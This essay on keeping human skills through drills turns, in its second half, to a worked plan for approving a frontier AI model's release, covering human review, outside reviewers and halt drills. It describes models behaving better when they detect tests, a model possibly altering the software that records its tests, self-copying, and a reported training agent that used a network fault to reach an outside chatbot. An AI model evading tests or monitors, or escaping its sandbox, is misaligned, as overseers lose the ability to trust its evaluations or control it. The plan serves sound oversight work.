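People can learn to pass a drill without learning to handle a real failure. The FAA warns in its circular that many hand-flown exercises are so familiar and repetitive that they may not measure a pilot's true skill. It suggests less predictable ones, such as a visual approach flown by hand from 20 miles out without a flight director, automatic thrust or guidance from air traffic control. The inspector general's auditors cite a 2013 NASA study that found pilots' responses to rehearsed emergencies may not carry over to real flights.

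An office can announce that a drill will happen this quarter without giving the day or the type of fault. It should also score the first case, before anyone has warmed up. RASG-PA quotes research in which pilots recovered up to 75% of their proficiency within five minutes of practice after a break. Such quick recovery is encouraging for retraining, but a pilot whose autopilot fails near the ground may not have five minutes to practise.

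Practice also tends to happen on easy cases. The FAA sensibly lets captains decide when conditions suit manual flying, but they will then practise mainly in good weather and light traffic, while the autopilot may fail in a storm. Airlines can use simulators for the difficult conditions. An office can have its officers practise on old cases that the AI got wrong, mixed with ordinary ones so that they don't conclude the tool is worse than it is.

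Drills on live cases can harm people. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 trials in which AI raised the share of examinations that found an adenoma by 8.1 percentage points. If that figure is right, a doctor who did 50 examinations a year without AI for practice would find no adenoma in about four patients in whom the AI would have helped find one. Recorded videos avoid this risk, but they don't train a doctor to steer the instrument. A hospital could instead have a colleague watch the AI's output on a separate screen and speak up before the examination ends.

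Drills can preserve a skill only if people learned it first. Casner and colleagues stress that their findings on hand control assume pilots mastered it at the start, and that the findings could become invalid if early training emphasises it less. Using a tool may not teach people the skill. In the three-phase colonoscopy trial, the inexperienced doctors found polyps in 39.5% of examinations with AI, up from 31.9%, but the improvement did not clearly last after the AI was removed.

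New staff should therefore learn the work before they get the tool. According to the inspector general's auditors, Airbus announced an A350 training plan in 2014 in which pilots fly manually in their first simulator session. A benefits agency could have new officers work without AI until they pass the drill, though they would process fewer cases in the meantime.

Restoring a skill is harder once an institution has stopped teaching it. The US Naval Academy dropped lessons in celestial navigation, then resumed them about a decade later, in 2015, partly because an attacker might disable satellite navigation. It could use the same stars and textbooks as before. An agency whose knowledge is mostly in its officers' heads has no such material to return to, so it should have them write the practice cases and explain the answers before they retire.

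## A worked plan for approving a frontier AI model

A developer that has trained a frontier model, one of the most capable in existence, has to decide whether to release it to the public. The decision qualifies for full unassisted review because some of the possible harms are irreversible and the developer has a large stake in the outcome. But there is too much evidence for anyone to read all of it without AI. The plan below applies the measures to this decision. It is an illustration with invented figures, not any company's practice.

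### How developers decide now

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework, took effect on 8 July. Under it, the company's experts assess its models' risks and draft a Risk Report, which colleagues then check for weak methods and missing evidence. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of implementing the policy, make the final decision. If they rely heavily on the argument that other companies' models pose similar risks anyway, the board and a group of independent trustees must also approve the report.

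Anthropic has to obtain an outside review of a Risk Report only if the report covers a model that the company considers capable of automating AI research or dramatically speeding it up, and the public version omits so much that readers can't judge the conclusions. The trustees can also request a review. Anthropic publishes Risk Reports every three to six months. If it releases a much more capable model in between, it publishes a separate analysis, which the rule on outside review doesn't clearly cover. Reviewers have 30 days to comment, so they may finish after the chief executive has decided, although Anthropic says it hopes to complete future reviews earlier.

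Anthropic also warns in the policy that AI systems may come to do much of the analysis behind risk assessment and may be skilled at deception. It recommends that developers then consider whether "much of the key evidence is suspect". But this recommendation is for the whole industry, and Anthropic says it can't commit to following such recommendations on its own. It also doesn't specify in its procedures for drafting and outside review whether drafters or reviewers may use AI. A report could therefore comply with the policy even if the model it assesses helped write it.

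In one section of its February 2026 report, Anthropic argued that Claude Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the report and found that the evidence didn't adequately support this, because it came from a small survey about how people used the model, in which Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed with the conclusion because further evidence had appeared after the model's release. In a separate review of the risk that the same model would commit sabotage, METR said it would have been less confident if the public hadn't already used the model for weeks without a major incident, a kind of evidence nobody has when they approve a release.

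In November 2026, OpenAI described its safeguards in *Managing frontier AI risk*, which distinguishes three stages: research, use by staff and public release. According to the Japanese news report *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (日本時事新聞, 2026), a model must pass a safety review before each move to the next stage, and OpenAI may stop training or withhold a model if the evidence falls short. Outsiders also test the most capable models before release. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders can accept or reject them under the oversight of a board committee.

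OpenAI wants to support such decisions with safety cases, which are structured, evidence-based arguments that a system is safe enough. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls them an "aspirational north star" and acknowledges how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), proposes legislation whose requirements would include risk assessments, outside testing and auditing, and evaluators who work inside each company with access like an employee's. He gave a reason for having such evaluators in an earlier essay, quoted by Ball (2026) in *Dario Amodei Wants Two More Years to Understand His Models*. He conceded that despite the length of Anthropic's reports, "we are still the ones choosing what to include and omit".

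Anthropic has already let in six METR evaluators, according to *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026). The company can't veto their conclusions, but it can still redact their evidence. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying that the evidence could help other developers.

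### Six steps and their cost

Suppose a developer's tests of a new model will produce 60,000 transcripts, and five people, including the chief executive, will decide whether to release the model. The plan has six steps. All the hours in it are assumptions, which a real developer should replace with its own measurements.

| Step | People | Total hours | Assumptions | What it could catch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
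| Fix thresholds | 5 | 80 | Two days each | Standards that loosen once results arrive |
| Read raw records | 10 | 167 | 500 records, 20 minutes each | Common faults that a summary omits |
| Seal verdicts | 5 | 60 | 12 hours each to read the case | Deference to the chief executive or to an AI |
| Outside review | 1 | 120 | Three weeks' work | Weak arguments that insiders accept |
| Use another developer's AI | 3 | 155 | 80 hours to set up, then 300 flags at 15 minutes each | Rare behaviour missing from the sample |
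| Halt drill | 8 | 104 | Two four-hour drills and 40 hours to prepare | Slow decisions and stop controls that fail |

The total is 686 hours, which costs about $103,000 at $150 an hour. If the steps postpone the release by four weeks and each week costs $50 million in lost revenue, the delay costs $200 million, nearly 2,000 times as much as the labour.

Suppose a disastrous release would cause $100 billion of harm and the plan would prevent one in ten such releases. By the earlier test of whether a review is worth its cost, and ignoring false alarms, a four-week delay is worthwhile only if the chance of a disastrous release is above 2%. For a one-week delay, the threshold is 0.5%. The developer should therefore shorten the delay by starting the outside review and the reading while its tests are still running, rather than try to save money on reviewers.

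### Fixing thresholds before the results arrive

Before testing starts, five people write down which results would block the release. For example, they might block it if the model hides its mistakes from users in more than 1% of test runs. At least one of the five should come from outside the team that built the model.

They also have to decide how to treat unclear results. In June 2026, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks and couldn't establish an upper limit on the model's abilities because it needed more hard tasks. The plan treats an unclear result like this as a crossed threshold until someone devises a better test, so that developers don't take it as evidence that the model is below the threshold.

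The wording of a threshold matters as much as the number in it. One of Anthropic's criteria for automated research is that AI progress has doubled in speed and that automation could plausibly explain much of the increase. Careful people could disagree about whether that has happened. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's models in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold.

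Anthropic says it can't yet specify in much detail which tests will show that a model has crossed a threshold. A developer can still set firm rules for the tests it has. It can also allow only the board to change a threshold once results are in, and require a published reason for the change.

### Reading a random sample of the records

Ten people then read 500 randomly chosen transcripts in full, without AI assistance, scores or summaries. By the earlier sample-size arithmetic, they have about a 95% chance of recognising at least one example of a fault that occurs in 1% of transcripts, if they recognise 60% of the examples they see.

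Suppose the developer's software reports that the model hid mistakes in 0.3% of runs, well below the 1% threshold. But the readers find that 12 of their 500 runs crashed and that the software counted them as passes. That is 2.4% of the sample, which suggests that about 750 to 2,500 of the 60,000 runs have the same problem. If the model would have hidden a mistake in all of those runs, the true rate could be around 2.7%. Under the rule for unclear results, the developer has to repeat the crashed runs before it can release the model.

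This is the same kind of error as the missing survey answer that METR found, and a person can catch it without understanding how the model works. But the readers can't detect it if the records themselves are wrong. Anthropic used Claude Opus 4.6 to debug the software that tested it, and a model in that role could in principle change what the software records. So people should write and check the small part of the software that saves the transcripts and draws the sample.

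The sample is nearly useless for detecting rare behaviour. If the model tries to copy itself to another computer in one run out of 10,000, the readers have about a 3% chance of recognising an example.

### Sealed verdicts

The five deciders read a case for release that the developer's experts wrote without AI. The experts may have used AI to run tests and analyse results, so they mark every figure that an AI helped produce and link it to the underlying records. Each decider then writes down "release", "don't release" or "undecided" for each danger, with a reason, and seals the answers before seeing any AI summary or talking to the others.

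Judging first did not make people's final answers more accurate overall in the experiments, so the plan keeps the sealed verdicts as separate evidence. This may be especially useful when one of the five is the chief executive, because if colleagues discuss the release before recording a view, nobody can tell later whether they were persuaded by the evidence or deferred to their employer.

The developer also has to decide in advance how many objections will delay the release. Suppose each decider objects to 60% of dangerous models and 10% of safe ones, and their errors are independent.

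| Rule | Dangerous models delayed | Safe models delayed |
|---|---|---|
| One objection is enough | 99% | 41% |
| Two objections are needed | 91% | 8% |

A sensible compromise is to require a written answer to a single objection and delay the release if there are two. The real figures would be worse because all five people read the same case. If the experts left out the decisive test, probably none of the five would notice, so the readers' findings should go directly to the deciders, not through the experts.

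### The outside reviewer

Meanwhile, an outside reviewer examines the full evidence for three weeks without AI. She may use a spreadsheet, ordinary statistical software and keyword search, and she chooses which raw records to see. Because the plan relies on only one such reviewer, she spends the last two days in a supervised room and writes her conclusions there.

The reviewer judges separately whether the developer's evidence supports its conclusion and whether she believes the conclusion. METR gave different answers to these two questions about Claude Opus 4.6. If the evidence doesn't support the conclusion, that should be enough to delay a release, even if she thinks the model is probably safe, because otherwise the developer has little reason to improve its evidence.

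Anthropic's criteria for outside reviewers are a good starting point. Reviewers must have experience with tests for dangerous abilities and know how such tests can mislead. They must have no financial interest in the company or close personal relationships there, and their income should not depend entirely on companies like it. Under the plan, the reviewer must also finish before the decision, and the developer must publish her two answers, even if it has to redact her reasons.

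### Advice from another developer's AI

Once the deciders have sealed their verdicts and the outside reviewer has submitted hers, two engineers have a different developer's model search all 60,000 transcripts. If the new model tried to copy itself in one run out of 10,000, the transcripts contain about six examples. A searching model with a 70% chance of recognising each example would almost certainly flag at least one, if the detections are independent. If it also wrongly flags 0.5% of the other transcripts, it produces about 300 false alarms, which would take a person about 75 hours to check.

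AI can do something here that the ten readers can't, so excluding it altogether would make the decision worse. But the six examples probably resemble one another, so an AI that misses the first may miss them all. Leading models from different developers also make many of the same errors, so a clean result is only modest evidence and should not cancel a human objection.

The new model's transcripts may reveal trade secrets or methods for making weapons, so the developer could run an open-weight model, one whose files anyone can download, on its own isolated computers. That model would probably be less capable than the best closed model, but its errors might differ more from those of the developer's own AI.

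### The halt drill

The last step tests whether the developer could stop the model after release. OpenAI's *Control Room* describes a central system that halts a research job's output within 35 seconds of a decision to intervene. Output also stops if the system itself fails. The system covers OpenAI's research computers, so a developer would need something similar for its public service.

A fast switch helps only if people decide quickly to use it. 日本時事新聞 reports that on 20 September 2026, an AI agent in training at OpenAI exploited a network fault to send questions to an outside chatbot. A monitoring system detected this within 15 minutes and a person started checking three minutes later, but the job stopped only after 2.5 hours. OpenAI then suspended the training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October while it investigated.

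In the drill, eight staff receive an alert at a time they don't expect, with raw logs and no AI to interpret them, because the AI that normally interprets them may be the one under suspicion. They decide whether to stop the model, then carry out that decision on a copy of the public service. One of the two alerts should be harmless, so that people don't learn to stop everything. If the team takes longer than a limit set beforehand, such as 30 minutes, the release waits until the team passes a second drill.

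The drill could reveal that the only person with authority to stop the model is on a flight, or that a hospital's software fails without it. The drill can't show that people would dare to stop a product that earns millions of dollars a day. Stopping the model also doesn't help if it has already caused the harm or copied itself elsewhere.

### Evidence that people can't judge unaided

One reader would need ten years to read all 60,000 transcripts at 20 minutes each. If long agent runs raised the average to two hours, the sample of 500 would take 1,000 hours, and the developer might have to let people read only random stretches of each transcript. Readers could then miss a plan that the model carried out in small steps over several hours.

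More time doesn't always help either. In METR's October assessment, much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very unsure how to combine them. Technical evidence about a model's internal workings is probably even harder to judge without AI, since software has to extract it.

People working without AI can still judge whether a test measures the danger it is meant to, whether staff counted the results by the agreed rules, and whether the conclusion follows. METR's main objections to the February survey were about questions of this kind. A developer should limit the unassisted review to such questions and disclose which parts of the case depend on AI.

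### Models that recognise tests

A model may behave better when it detects signs that it is being tested. METR warned that this might have weakened Anthropic's assessment of how Opus 4.6 behaves. METR also noted some minor misbehaviour that the assessment had missed, and thought it might have missed more.

Suppose a model never misbehaves when it suspects a test, but misbehaves in 5% of other runs. If it suspects a test in 96% of test runs, the developer will see misbehaviour in only 0.2% of them (4% × 5%), a rate 25 times too low. None of the plan's first five steps corrects this, because they all use the same test records. A larger sample would not correct it either, because it would only give a more precise estimate of the same 0.2% rate.

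The developer could draw half of the sample from its own staff's real work with the model before public release. OpenAI's middle stage provides such records, and the company reviews the alerts from that stage before it releases its most capable models. But staff use is itself risky because it can give the model access to the internet, internal messages and the company's source code. A developer that adds this step should set thresholds and run the halt drill before staff start using the model. The model might still recognise that its users are employees.

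### Commercial pressure and the shortage of reviewers

A company that waits four weeks may lose customers to one that doesn't. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledges that commercial incentives can lead to a race to the bottom, and Anthropic says in its policy that a developer that pauses alone could leave the least careful companies to set the pace. A voluntary plan is therefore most likely to fail when a rival is about to release a better model, which may be when the developer most needs the plan.

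A strong board can resist some of this pressure. In court testimony quoted by the campaign group Not For Private Gain (2026), Zico Kolter, who chairs OpenAI's safety committee, said the committee had twice formally asked for models to be delayed. This shows that such a committee can slow a release, but not how it would act if a delay threatened the company's survival.

Legislation would put rival developers under the same rules, and Amodei argues that complying with them should not protect a company from liability for harm. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports that his proposals have had a chilly reception outside Anthropic. Among the critics who want more, Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports his positions on liability and state law but considers even the standard Anthropic sets for others "woefully inadequate".

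Any such law would need reviewers. If five developers each released six major models a year, the plan's three-week outside reviews would take 3,600 hours a year, or slightly less than two full-time reviewers. A thorough review might need a team of six for a month, in which case the 30 releases would take about 28,800 hours, or 14 to 15 full-time reviewers.

Even 15 people may be hard to find, because they must be experts with no financial or close personal ties to the companies, which hire many of the people with the right experience. Anthropic says that no well-established organisations or procedures exist for such reviews. Its *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) names SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators alongside METR, so the pool is growing. Developers could pay into a common fund that trains reviewers and assigns them to releases, so that no reviewer has to please the company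 whose model she is judging.
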